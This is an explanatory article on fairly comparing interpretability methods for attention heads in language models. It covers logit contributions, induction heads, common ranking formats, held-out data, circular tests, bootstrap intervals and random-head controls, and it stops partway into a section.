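# How to compare attention-head interpretability methods fairly without a standard benchmark or shared ground truth

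## What an attention head does and what methods claim about it

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. It moves information from some positions in a text to others, and a large model contains a thousand or more heads. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have proposed many methods that describe what a single head does, such as writing the names of months, or identify the heads a model needs for some task. These methods can give conflicting results, and nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against.

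### From tokens to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The splits can look odd, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for visualising heads, gives the example of the year 1776, which the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 cuts into "1" and "776".

The model turns each token into a vector, which starts a running sum at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. A layer consists of a set of attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step called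 layer normalisation, a token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row in the unembedding matrix. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next.

Layers only add to the stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs contributed at that position. Multiplying a single head's contribution by the row for "July" therefore gives the amount that head added directly to the score of "July". Many methods for interpreting heads rely on this calculation.

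The running example is a model of about 7 billion parameters with 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and each head works internally with vectors of 128 numbers (32 × 128 = 4,096). The table of models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) lists Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, with the same layer count, head count and head width.

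### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues break the work of a head into three steps. At every position $j$ up to the current position $t$, the head multiplies the residual stream $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector $v_j$ of 128 numbers. It then averages the value vectors, with an attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ for each position; the weights are positive and sum to one. Finally a second matrix, $W_O$, takes the average back up to 4,096 numbers, and the head adds the result to the stream. In one line, the head output is

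$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j .$$

Each term of the sum is what the head brings over from one source position.

The attention weights come from a separate calculation. The head uses two more matrices to compute a query vector at position $t$ and a key vector at each $j$, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the weight. Researchers call this half of the head the QK circuit, and it determines where the head reads. The other half, $W_V$ followed by $W_O$, is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes. To show that the two halves can be separated, Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model twice, recording all attention weights the first time and holding them fixed the second time. In a model that has only attention layers, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens.

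Looking at the QK side alone can mislead, though many people start there because attention weights make appealing visualizations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two findings from 2019 that exposed the problem. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction, and Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones a model needed.

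*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates why with a small example. A model has to answer "Yuki" from a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. Head A puts an attention weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower", but its OV circuit writes in a direction unrelated to "Yuki", so it adds about zero to that logit. Head B attends with a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3. Head A therefore ranks higher when heads are scored by attention, but Head B ranks higher when they are scored by $u_y^\top(\alpha_{t,j} W_O v_j)$, where $u_y$ is the unembedding row of the answer token. The two methods tend to agree when the model can copy the answer straight from the passage, so the difference is easy to miss on simple retrieval tasks.

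### Three kinds of claim

Papers on attention heads make at least three kinds of claims, which are worth distinguishing because evidence for one kind may not support another.

A description states what a head writes or does. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applied SOMP, an algorithm that rebuilds a head's output from a few rows of the unembedding matrix, to Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads. With trivia questions as input, the top five tokens for head 14 of layer 25 were December, July, April, October and February, so the label "Months" was an obvious choice. Other labels are less obvious. The paper labels head 27 of layer 18 "Politics" based on the tokens COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden and Clinton, but "Recent news and history" would fit about as well.

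A ranking orders heads by their relevance to a concept or task and usually yields a top-k set. It need not show what any head does. Gema and colleagues rank heads with Logit-Contribution Scoring, which applies the formula above to questions about a sentence hidden in a long text. Basile and colleagues ranked the heads of Mistral-7B by their relevance to country names and found that flipping the sign of the top 8, or 0.8 per cent of the model's heads, noticeably hurt its answers to questions about countries.

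A causal account explains how heads work together to produce a behaviour. The best-known one covers how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a bottle of milk to someone, where the correct answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to several groups of heads, as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group, the name movers, attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", which they copy. A common tool for building such accounts is activation patching, which *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as replacing an internal activation with an alternative, such as the one the model produces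 on a different input, and observing the effect on the output.

Each kind of claim can also be wrong in a different way. A description is doubtful if the head writes something else on other text. A ranking is doubtful if removing the top heads does no more damage than removing others. A causal account is doubtful if editing an early head doesn't change the later heads as predicted. A description can therefore be correct even if the head hardly affects anything, and a ranking can be useful even if nobody can describe the heads in it.

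Even two rankings for the same task may share few of their top heads. Gema and colleagues compared their top ten heads with the top ten from activation patching and found 2 in common on one model and 3 on another. This is well above chance, since two random sets of ten out of 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 on average. They conclude that their top-k heads should be treated as a group that jointly carries out retrieval, and that the ranking does not show which individual heads are indispensable.

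### Why nobody holds the answers

Developers design the training process, but the network learns its capabilities without anyone having to understand how they work, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. There is therefore no programmer to ask what a head does, as there would be with ordinary software. The division into heads is an engineering choice made before training, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide along such architectural lines. Researchers can build small models whose mechanism they know in advance, but this does not establish how a model that learned from ordinary text works.

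One attention head can have several jobs. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by hand. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns called features, and read the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten looked closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90 per cent of heads do at least two different things. The estimate depends on human judgement about what counts as related, and they grant that they may have missed some single-purpose heads. They checked one head, 10.2 (layer 10, head 2), by other means. It appeared both to copy digits seen earlier in a text and to complete the random-looking strings at the ends of web links. They built a dataset for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both datasets, the loss changed most when they removed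 10.2. *Successor Heads* (2023) similarly found a single head that both continues ordered sequences and completes acronyms.

A single MLP neuron writes along one direction in the residual stream, while a head in the running example can write in up to 128 independent directions. Luger and colleagues observe that a head can therefore write unrelated signals that later layers can distinguish.

Conversely, many heads can share one job. In GPT-2 XL, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identified 38 heads that map a country to its capital. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on that task from 0.88 to zero, while removing random heads left it at 0.86. For plain copying, removing 150 heads lowered accuracy only from 0.99 to 0.69. The jobs also overlap. Removing the 99 heads for "object to superclass" (a sparrow is a bird) cut accuracy on an unrelated control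 task from 0.71 to 0.41, so it is unclear what the correct label for one of those heads would be.

A head's importance can also depend on which other heads are present. In GPT-2 Small, head L10H7 lowers the score of words the model was about to repeat. When researchers ablate it, a second head, L11H10, often compensates, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023). Luger and colleagues think some functions may be shared more strongly, so that they are visible only when several heads are examined together, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model.

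### The induction head

The induction head comes closer than any other head type to having an agreed function, which is to continue patterns. If "Harry Potter" occurs early in a text and the model later reaches "Harry" again, an induction head raises the score of "Potter" as the next word.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism, which takes two heads, in two-layer models without MLPs. A head in the first layer attends from every token to the one before it, and so writes information about "Harry" into the residual stream at the position of "Potter". The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at the second "Harry" best matches the position of "Potter", because that position carries information about "Harry". Its OV circuit then copies "Potter" from there. One-layer models cannot implement this mechanism. The first head writes its information at a position where it cannot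 directly affect the prediction, so a method that scores only direct contributions to the logits would not count this contribution, although the induction head depends on it.

Reading the weights is much harder in larger models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The test is hard because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens. They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. Drawing on 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations, they rated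 their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. Theoretical work has also focused on small models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved for a simplified task and architecture that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and found in experiments that 3 of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head.

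The induction label has a mechanism and a test, which is more than most labels have, but it is still unclear exactly which heads it covers. Kissane and colleagues found that the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small respond to different things. They measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would predict. Head 5.5 scores about 0.7 when a single token repeats, while head 5.1 stays below 0.3 and rises above 0.7 only when two or more tokens in a row match. When they altered real examples so that only one token still matched, head 5.1's score dropped from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

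Other heads do something like induction but don't pass the literal test, and the induction score does not track them. Luger and colleagues describe one that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream", matching on sound rather than token. The boundaries between related labels are also unclear. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces "symbolic induction heads" and discusses whether they are just ordinary induction heads and how far they overlap with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* treats induction heads and function-vector heads as distinct but correlated.

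### Labels that changed with the data

A label that fits the data it was based on can fail on other data. Earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 had identified "line width" heads, which count the characters since the last line break. Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on a broad sample of text and found three unrelated behaviours: it attends between line breaks, between the pieces of a long word, and between the two halves of a year. The examples suggested that it did the last of these for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

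Another head in the same model attends from a country to a city that does not belong to it. In 98 per cent of 185 test sentences, each listing four cities of one country and one foreign city, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text, however, many of the head's strongest examples did not fit this rule, and some had nothing to do with places. A method tested only on the 185 sentences would score almost perfectly despite giving an incomplete description of the head.

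Previous work had found that the "answer selection" head picks the right option in multiple-choice questions. On the broad sample, none of its top examples were multiple-choice questions, and Luger and colleagues came to see it as a more general head that finds whatever the model has marked as relevant and copies it. They lean towards calling this one function but are not sure, partly because they have looked at only a handful of examples and partly because they cannot yet describe the function precisely enough to test it against the rest.

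## Giving every method the same task, data and budget

Suppose a researcher wants to compare several methods for finding the heads that a model uses to produce country names. One method returns a list of tokens for each head, another gives each head a score, and another returns a direction in the residual stream. These outputs have no common scale, so the researcher first needs to convert them to a common format. The researcher also needs to test every method under the same conditions, with enough questions to tell a real difference from noise.

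### A ranking as the common format

A ranking of heads for one concept is usually the easiest format to share, because almost every method can supply one. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 algorithms for finding circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. It similarly stores each result as a set of scores for the model's components, together with the model, task and settings that produced them.

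To turn token lists into a ranking of heads, Basile and colleagues kept only the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to country names. They used SOMP to rebuild each head's output from those rows alone, typically in 50 steps, and ranked the heads by the share of variance the rebuilt output explained. For comparison, they used the Logit Lens, which multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix, and scored each head by its average logit for the same country tokens.

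Similar conversions exist for other outputs, and each one discards something.

| What the method returns | How to get one score per head | What the conversion loses |
|---|---|---|
| A list of tokens for each head | Measure how much of the head's output the concept's words explain | Whatever the head writes outside the word list |
| A positive or negative score for each head | Sort by the score or by its absolute value | With the score, heads that suppress the concept fall to the bottom; with the absolute value, they mix with heads that promote it |
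| A direction in the residual stream | Measure how far each head's output moves the stream along it | How heads combine to produce the direction |
| A gate between 0 and 1 for each head | Sort by gate value | The fact that training set the gates jointly, so one gate may depend on another |
| A circuit of connections between components | Add up the scores of each head's connections | Which connections matter, and any role for the MLPs |

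Converting a method's output to a common format can lose enough information to decide the comparison. Seth and colleagues ran six algorithms on GPT-2 Small with the John-and-Mary task (indirect object identification). One of them, ACDC, removes connections as long as performance stays within a tolerance, so the size of its circuit varies. When they forced its result into a fixed number of components, the circuit recovered only 0.21 of the behaviour, against 1.00 for three algorithms that use gradients. They blame the conversion, not ACDC's search. Another algorithm, CD-T, recovered 0.89, but 12 of its top 15 components were MLPs, which a comparison of heads alone would leave out.

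The ranking then needs a cut-off, k, and comparing methods at one value of k is not enough. Basile and colleagues inverted the top heads of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that accepts images, and measured its accuracy relative to the unaltered model. On handwritten digits, relative accuracy fell to 0.28 with SOMP's top 16 heads and 0.73 with the Logit Lens's, but with 32 heads the figures were nearly equal, at 0.12 and 0.14. On photographs of textures, the order of the methods changed with k. Inverting 8 heads left accuracy slightly lower with the Logit Lens's choices than with SOMP's (0.97 against 1.01), while inverting 32 left it much lower with SOMP's (0.58 against 1.02).

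### What to hold equal

Every method should be run on the same model and, where possible, the same prompts. Gema and colleagues compared Logit-Contribution Scoring with an older method that raises a head's score when the token it attends to most is also the token the model generates. They ran the older method on the simple copying task it was designed for, and again on NoLiMa, the benchmark they used for their own method, in which the answer need not share any words with the relevant passage. They then removed each set of top 50 heads from Qwen3-8B and measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the generated answer and the correct one. ROUGE-L was 0.40 with no heads removed, 0.29 without the older method's heads from the copying task, 0.34 without its heads from NoLiMa, and zero without the heads from Logit-Contribution Scoring. Running the older method on NoLiMa did not narrow the gap between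 the methods, so a difference in data does not explain it.

They also changed one part of their own method at a time, which is more informative than comparing two complete methods. A version that used attention weights instead of contributions to the logit left ROUGE-L at 0.15. More than half of the gap between the old and new methods on this model (the drop from 0.34 to 0.15) therefore came from using attention differently, and the rest came from looking at what heads write. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention version did more damage with 20 heads, leaving ROUGE-L at 0.12, compared with 0.37 for the logit version.

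Methods given the same number of prompts can still receive different information. Many of the algorithms in CircuitKIT need pairs of prompts, one normal and one altered so that the answer changes, while CD-T needs only the normal ones. A researcher who builds careful pairs gives the algorithms that use them extra knowledge about the task, and should say so.

Differences in token positions are easier to overlook. Basile and colleagues averaged each head's output over the whole prompt, while Gema and colleagues scored heads only at the steps where the model generated a correct answer token. A head that writes country names only when the model answers would look weak when averaged over the whole prompt. The cleanest solution is to score every method at the same positions, then repeat the comparison using the positions each method's developers chose.

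Every method that relies on a concept word list should get the same list, including any corrections made for one method. For Gemma3-12B, Basile and colleagues had to limit their sentiment words to those that form a single token, because SOMP tended to pick heads that specialise in individual letters when the list included longer words that the tokenizer splits into pieces.

The comparison should also use the same number of heads, the same intervention and the same metric for every method. In the CircuitKIT comparison, the algorithm EAP-GP beat the algorithm IBCircuit by 1.00 to 0.49 when Seth and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the altered prompt. When they set everything outside it to zero, EAP-GP lost by 0.22 to 0.71. They ran each algorithm only once, on one task, but the result shows that the same methods can rank differently in two papers that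 use different interventions.

Tuning effort is the hardest condition to equalise, because papers seldom report how many settings their authors tried. SOMP requires a choice of step count and word list, Logit-Contribution Scoring requires a threshold for which answers count as correct, and IBCircuit requires two weights and a training length. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a favoured method on the test questions, reports the best, and runs each rival once with default settings. If all 20 were equally good and each result had an independent chance error of about 0.05, the best would still look about 0.09 better than it is. In practice, the settings are tested on the same questions and their errors partly overlap, so the bias is usually smaller, but it always favours the method with more attempts. A fair budget gives each method the same number of trials, or the same computing time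 if one method's trials take far more computing than another's.

### Separate data for selecting and testing

Trying several settings does no harm if you choose between them on data other than the test set. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a good example. They found circuits on one set of prompts, scored them on 100 validation prompts and measured their behaviour on 100 different test prompts. One of their interventions replaced activations with averages, which they computed on a further 100 prompts rather than on the test set. They compared only circuits of equal size.

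Their results also show that researchers should choose the validation score carefully. On the validation prompts, they measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. On the test prompts, they counted how often its answers were correct by the task's standard, which for most tasks meant matching the full model's own answers. Across the outputs of four discovery methods, the circuit with the better validation score did worse on the test in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. Some disagreement is natural because a tiny change in probability can flip an answer, but a researcher who tunes every method on one measure and tests on another may well discard the better setting.

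Basile and colleagues selected their country heads on training questions and tested them on others. Gema and colleagues tested on 800 trials they had not used for selection. A stricter split would also use different answers for selection and testing. If "France" is in the word list and is also the answer to many test questions, we can't tell from the test whether the heads serve countries in general or only those on the list. Selecting heads with half of the countries and testing them on the other half would distinguish these cases.

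### Circularity

Separate data protects against overfitting, but a comparison can still be circular, meaning that the test favours a method because it measures the same quantity the method ranks by. For example, a method might rank heads by how much they add to the logit of the correct answer, and the test might remove the top heads and measure that same logit. Layer normalisation aside, the logit is a sum of direct contributions, and head $i$ contributes $u_y^\top h_i$, its output times the answer's unembedding row. If the later layers did not react, setting $h_i$ to zero would change the logit by exactly $-u_y^\top h_i$. A head that adds 1.3 to the logit would lower it by 1.3 when removed, whatever else the head does, so the test would only repeat the method's selection on new questions.

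Activation patching already ranks heads by the effect of an intervention, so an ablation test with the same output measure is more circular for it than for SOMP. SOMP ranks heads by the share of their output that country names explain, so a head with a tiny output can rank high. But testing SOMP by inverting its chosen heads is still partly circular, because inverting heads that write country names directly pushes the model's output away from country answers.

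A circular test confirms that the selected heads push up the answer on questions the method has not seen. It is much weaker evidence that the heads carry out retrieval, or that one method finds better heads than another.

The remedy is to add outcomes less closely related to the score used to select the heads. Gema and colleagues measured generated text as well as logits, and they tested directly for circularity using heads that raise the answer's logit from other parts of the text. They also removed their top 50 heads on two other long-text benchmarks. On NoLiMa, removing their heads had reduced performance more than removing the older method's heads in all six models. On the two other benchmarks, removing their heads reduced performance the most in 6 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so their advantage was considerably smaller on tasks less like the one used for selection.

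Basile and colleagues did something similar with toxic language. They selected heads using one list of toxic words, then measured toxicity with a separate classifier and with words they had kept off the list. A drop in the listed words alone might have meant only that the intervention suppressed those words. On one of their two sets of prompts, inverting 8 heads reduced the number of responses flagged by the classifier by 17 per cent but did not change the frequency of the withheld words. Inverting 16 heads reduced that frequency by 22 per cent.

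### What 100 questions can resolve

Suppose method A's top 8 heads and method B's top 8 heads each go through the same ablation test with 100 questions. The model answers 48 correctly without A's heads and 53 without B's. A lower score means the heads mattered more, so A appears to win by 5 percentage points.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured accuracy $p$ over $n$ questions, is

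$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05 .$$

Each accuracy is therefore uncertain by as much as the gap itself, and the test does not show which method is better. If the two methods had used different questions, the standard error of the gap would be larger still, about 0.07, and the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.19.

Testing both methods on the same questions helps because some questions are hard whichever heads are ablated, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Say the model gets 46 questions right under both ablations and 45 wrong under both. Of the remaining 9, it gets 7 right only when B's heads are ablated and 2 right only when A's are. Only these 9 questions distinguish the methods, and the standard error of the accuracy gap drops to about 0.03.

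A paired bootstrap computes the interval for the gap without a formula. The researcher draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps both results for each question drawn, and calculates the gap on this new set. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the gaps is the interval, in this case about −0.01 to 0.11. The same procedure works for graded scores such as ROUGE-L.

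This is a clear improvement, but the interval still includes zero. A sample of 100 questions is too small to establish a gap of 0.05 even in the best case, where the methods differ on only 5 questions and all 5 favour A. Chance would produce a result this one-sided about 6 per cent of the time. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the paired interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.08, which excludes zero, while the unpaired interval is roughly −0.02 to 0.12, which still includes it.

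The unit for resampling should be the test prompt. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with three sources of replacement activations, used the same sources for every circuit, and averaged the three results before resampling prompts. Counting the three results as separate observations would have made the intervals too narrow.

### How much the selected heads depend on the sample

The interval above treats the two lists of heads as fixed, but each method might have picked different heads with other selection prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits of connections vary in this way. They tested edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The models were GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were indirect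 object identification, subject-verb agreement and completing a year so that it is later than a given one.

They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for a circuit on each. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, which averaged 0.561. Two top-ten lists of heads with that score would share about 7 heads. The circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44 per cent of inputs on average, so many of them were poor explanations as well as unstable.

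New prompts from the same source gave a higher Jaccard index of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799, though the paraphrases did not cover subject-verb agreement. Oddly, new data changed the circuits less than resampled data did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 per cent of the original prompts, with repeats making up the rest.

The instability starts with variation between prompts. Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, and with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. Heads whose scores are within 10 per cent of each other can then easily swap places, and when this happens around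 rank k, the top-k set changes.

Settings had an even larger effect. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed how the algorithm combined scores and what it used as replacement activations. The new circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the reference circuit. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so they shared 3. The difference in size partly explains the low index, which could not have exceeded 0.36. Yet the two circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 20 and 19 per cent of inputs, so a check of their behaviour would not have revealed how few connections they shared.

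They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. For a top-ten list, that means about 9 heads in common. Whole components may be more stable than connections. Seth and colleagues report values between 0.80 and 0.92 for 12 combinations of model and task, but they used only three random seeds for each, and their sets contain a large share of all components, which raises the overlap expected by chance.

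Méloux and colleagues expect the problem to affect any method that averages scores over limited data and then applies a cut-off. They did not test head rankings, so anyone comparing head rankings should measure their stability directly. For a method that averages one score per prompt, this takes very little compute because the researcher can store the scores once and recompute the average for each resample. Running the ablation test on perhaps 20 of the resulting top-k sets shows how much the gap between methods depends on the selection prompts. Methods that learn gates, such as Causal Head Gating, also need to be run with several random seeds.

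### Ties and chance overlap

How a comparison handles ties can make two top-k sets look similar or different, even when the scores are fixed. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with 8 layers of 128 heads each (1,024 in all) to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training had forced 75 per cent of the weights to zero. In each model, they ranked heads by how many of the circuit's connections ran through them and took the top ten.

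The two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666, equivalent to about 8 heads in common. But many heads had the same count, and the code broke ties by listing order, so the same heads could fill the remaining places in both models' lists. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, equivalent to about half a head in common, although the circuits and scores were unchanged.

Overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much would occur by chance. When groups of connections were compared between the two models, the overlap index was 0.163, but random draws that favoured high-scoring groups gave 0.155, so the result is weak evidence of a common core. Repeated searches on the same model agreed much better, at 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size in the 75 per cent sparse model reached 0.75 to 0.77.

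Coarser findings were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of their circuits, and the order stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented attention heads differently. A ranking can therefore be reliable even when it is uncertain which components belong to the circuit.

Sheng and Fu found low overlap between two differently trained models, which is not evidence that two methods would disagree about one model. Ties, however, can affect any top-k comparison. They are most likely with methods that count matches, where many heads score zero, and with gates that end up at exactly 0 or 1. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the scoring rule, the cut-off, the way of breaking ties and the random baseline. If the heads at ranks k and k + 1 are tied, the researcher can choose a different k, or average the test result over several random ways of breaking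 the tie.

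## Random heads as a control, and why beating them is not enough

Removing any 16 heads from a model can damage its answers, so researchers usually run the same test on randomly chosen heads as on a method's top-k set. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60 without the selected heads but stays near 0.80 without random ones, the fall depends on which heads were removed, not just how many. But this control does not show whether the damage is specific to the concept, or whether a much simpler method would have found equally good heads.

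It is also easy to beat. Suppose that 20 of the 1,024 heads in the running example matter for country names and the rest do nothing. The chance that a random set of 16 misses all 20 is

$$\frac{\binom{1004}{16}}{\binom{1024}{16}} \approx 0.73 .$$

About 24 per cent of random sets contain exactly one of the 20 useful heads, and fewer than 4 per cent contain two or more. If these 20 heads matter equally, a method that picks 2 of them and 14 useless heads beats about 96 per cent of random sets, while one that picks 12 of them beats practically all. Both methods pass the control, and so will almost any method with some information about the task.

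Failing to beat random heads is more informative than beating them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes an attempt to protect vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from misleading labels planted in an image. On the easy and medium versions of a test with 3,166 questions, removing the selected heads gave between 5 fewer and 1 more correct answers than removing random heads from the same layers. On the hard version, it gave 28 more. Removing the selected heads improved on the unaltered model by only about one percentage point, and without the control, that gain could have been mistaken for evidence that the selection worked. The paper does not claim that its selection is better on this test, and it used only one random set of heads for each version.

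### How many random sets to draw

If the selected set were no better than a random one, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of itself and $R$ random sets. When $b$ of the random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value is therefore

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1} .$$

With ten random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the selected heads beat every set by a wide margin. It takes 19 sets to reach 0.05, and more if the researcher makes several comparisons. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 ways of selecting heads in a vision-language model. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value for one selection is 0.048, but correcting for 12 comparisons raises it to 0.57. For the two most promising selections they drew 250 sets, which lowers the corrected minimum to 12/251, or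 0.048.

Scoring many random sets of heads can take little compute. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small once and stored the effects. Huang could then score 1,000 random sets of five heads by averaging the stored effects, without running the model again. This shortcut works only when a set's score is the mean of its heads' separate effects. If the score is the effect of removing all five heads together, each random set needs its own run, because the joint effect can be larger or smaller than the separate effects suggest.

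Comparing selected heads with a single random set of heads can be misleading. Kadir and Sonntag forced 100 heads to attend to one part of an image and measured how much more probable the right answer became when that part contained it than when it did not. The 12 selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Individual random sets with the same number of heads in each layer scored between −0.34 and 0.84, and no selected set beat its random counterparts with a p-value below 0.14. A researcher who had drawn only one random set could have reported a large win or a large loss for the selected heads. According to Kadir and Sonntag, two earlier papers on such heads each used a single draw.

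The spread also varies from model to model. In *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026), a study of models that process speech, the accuracies of five random sets differed by up to 0.642 on one model but only 0.025 on another. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found a similar contrast between two language models of about a billion parameters. On Pythia 1B, the random set originally reported scored 36.05 per cent, while eight further sets averaged 8 per cent. On OLMo 1B, all the draws fell within about one percentage point. According to the paper, one draw is adequate when its result is close to that of the unaltered model, but a researcher can't tell from one draw whether the spread is wide or narrow.

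### Matching by layer

Heads drawn at random from the whole model differ from selected heads in ways unrelated to the concept, most obviously in depth. A change in an early layer alters the input to nearly every later layer, while a head in the last layer has almost nothing after it. If a method mostly selects heads from layers where any interference does a lot of damage, it will beat random heads even if it chooses badly within those layers.

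In a layer-matched control, each random set has the same number of heads in each layer as the selection being tested. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a selection with two heads from layer 10, one from layer 15 and one from layer 19. Each random set then has four heads, split across those layers in the same way. The paper uses 120 such sets for each random seed.

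In Huang's experiment, removing random heads had nearly twice the effect when they came from the same layers as the selected heads. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of words, and four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers. Removing a selected head lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, measured on examples not used to select the heads. The average was 0.029 for random heads from anywhere in the model and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. The selected heads still had a larger effect than all 1,000 random sets of both kinds.

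Drawing random heads from the same range of layers as the selected heads is a weaker control than matching the number of heads in each layer. Das did both on one model with sets of 100 heads. Two sets matched only by range both scored higher than eight of the ten sets matched layer by layer.

A large selection can leave too few heads for a random control. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), the largest selection had 512 heads and took more than half of some late layers, so those layers had too few heads left for a separate control set of equal size. The paper used the lowest-scoring heads in those layers instead, so the control was no longer random and shared some heads with the selection.

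Layer matching also does not measure how well a method finds the right layers, which may be a real part of what it achieves. Kadir and Sonntag report both layer-matched sets and sets drawn from any layer. Reporting both is better because a method that beats only the sets drawn from any layer has found useful layers but not useful heads within them.

### Matching by output size

Two heads in the same layer can write vectors with very different norms. Replacing a head's output $h$ with zero changes the residual stream by $-h$, and flipping its sign changes the stream by $-2h$, so the same intervention disturbs the stream more when the head's output is large. Intervening on the selected heads might therefore do more damage than intervening on other heads in the same layer simply because the selected heads have larger outputs.

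The researcher can record each head's average output norm on the selection prompts, then build a control set by replacing each selected head with one from the same layer that has a similar norm. If each of 8 selected heads has three candidate replacements, and no two selected heads share a candidate, there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible control sets. Many of these sets overlap, so they are not 6,561 independent controls.

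*ObserverBench* (2026) used a control of this type for eight heads that retrieve a value from the prompt. Each control head came from the same layer as its selected head and shared its keys and values, as groups of heads do in many recent models. The controls also had to be similar to the selected heads in output length and in how selectively they attended to the target. On 256 fresh prompts, removing the selected heads reduced the model's preference for the right answer much more than removing the controls did.

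The paper was right not to match controls on the causal effect of removing a head, since a control with the same effect as the selected heads would tie with them by construction. Matching on output size carries a milder version of this risk. If heads matter for the task because their outputs are large, the matched control hides part of a real difference, so it is worth reporting the result both with and without size matching.

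### Heads selected for something else

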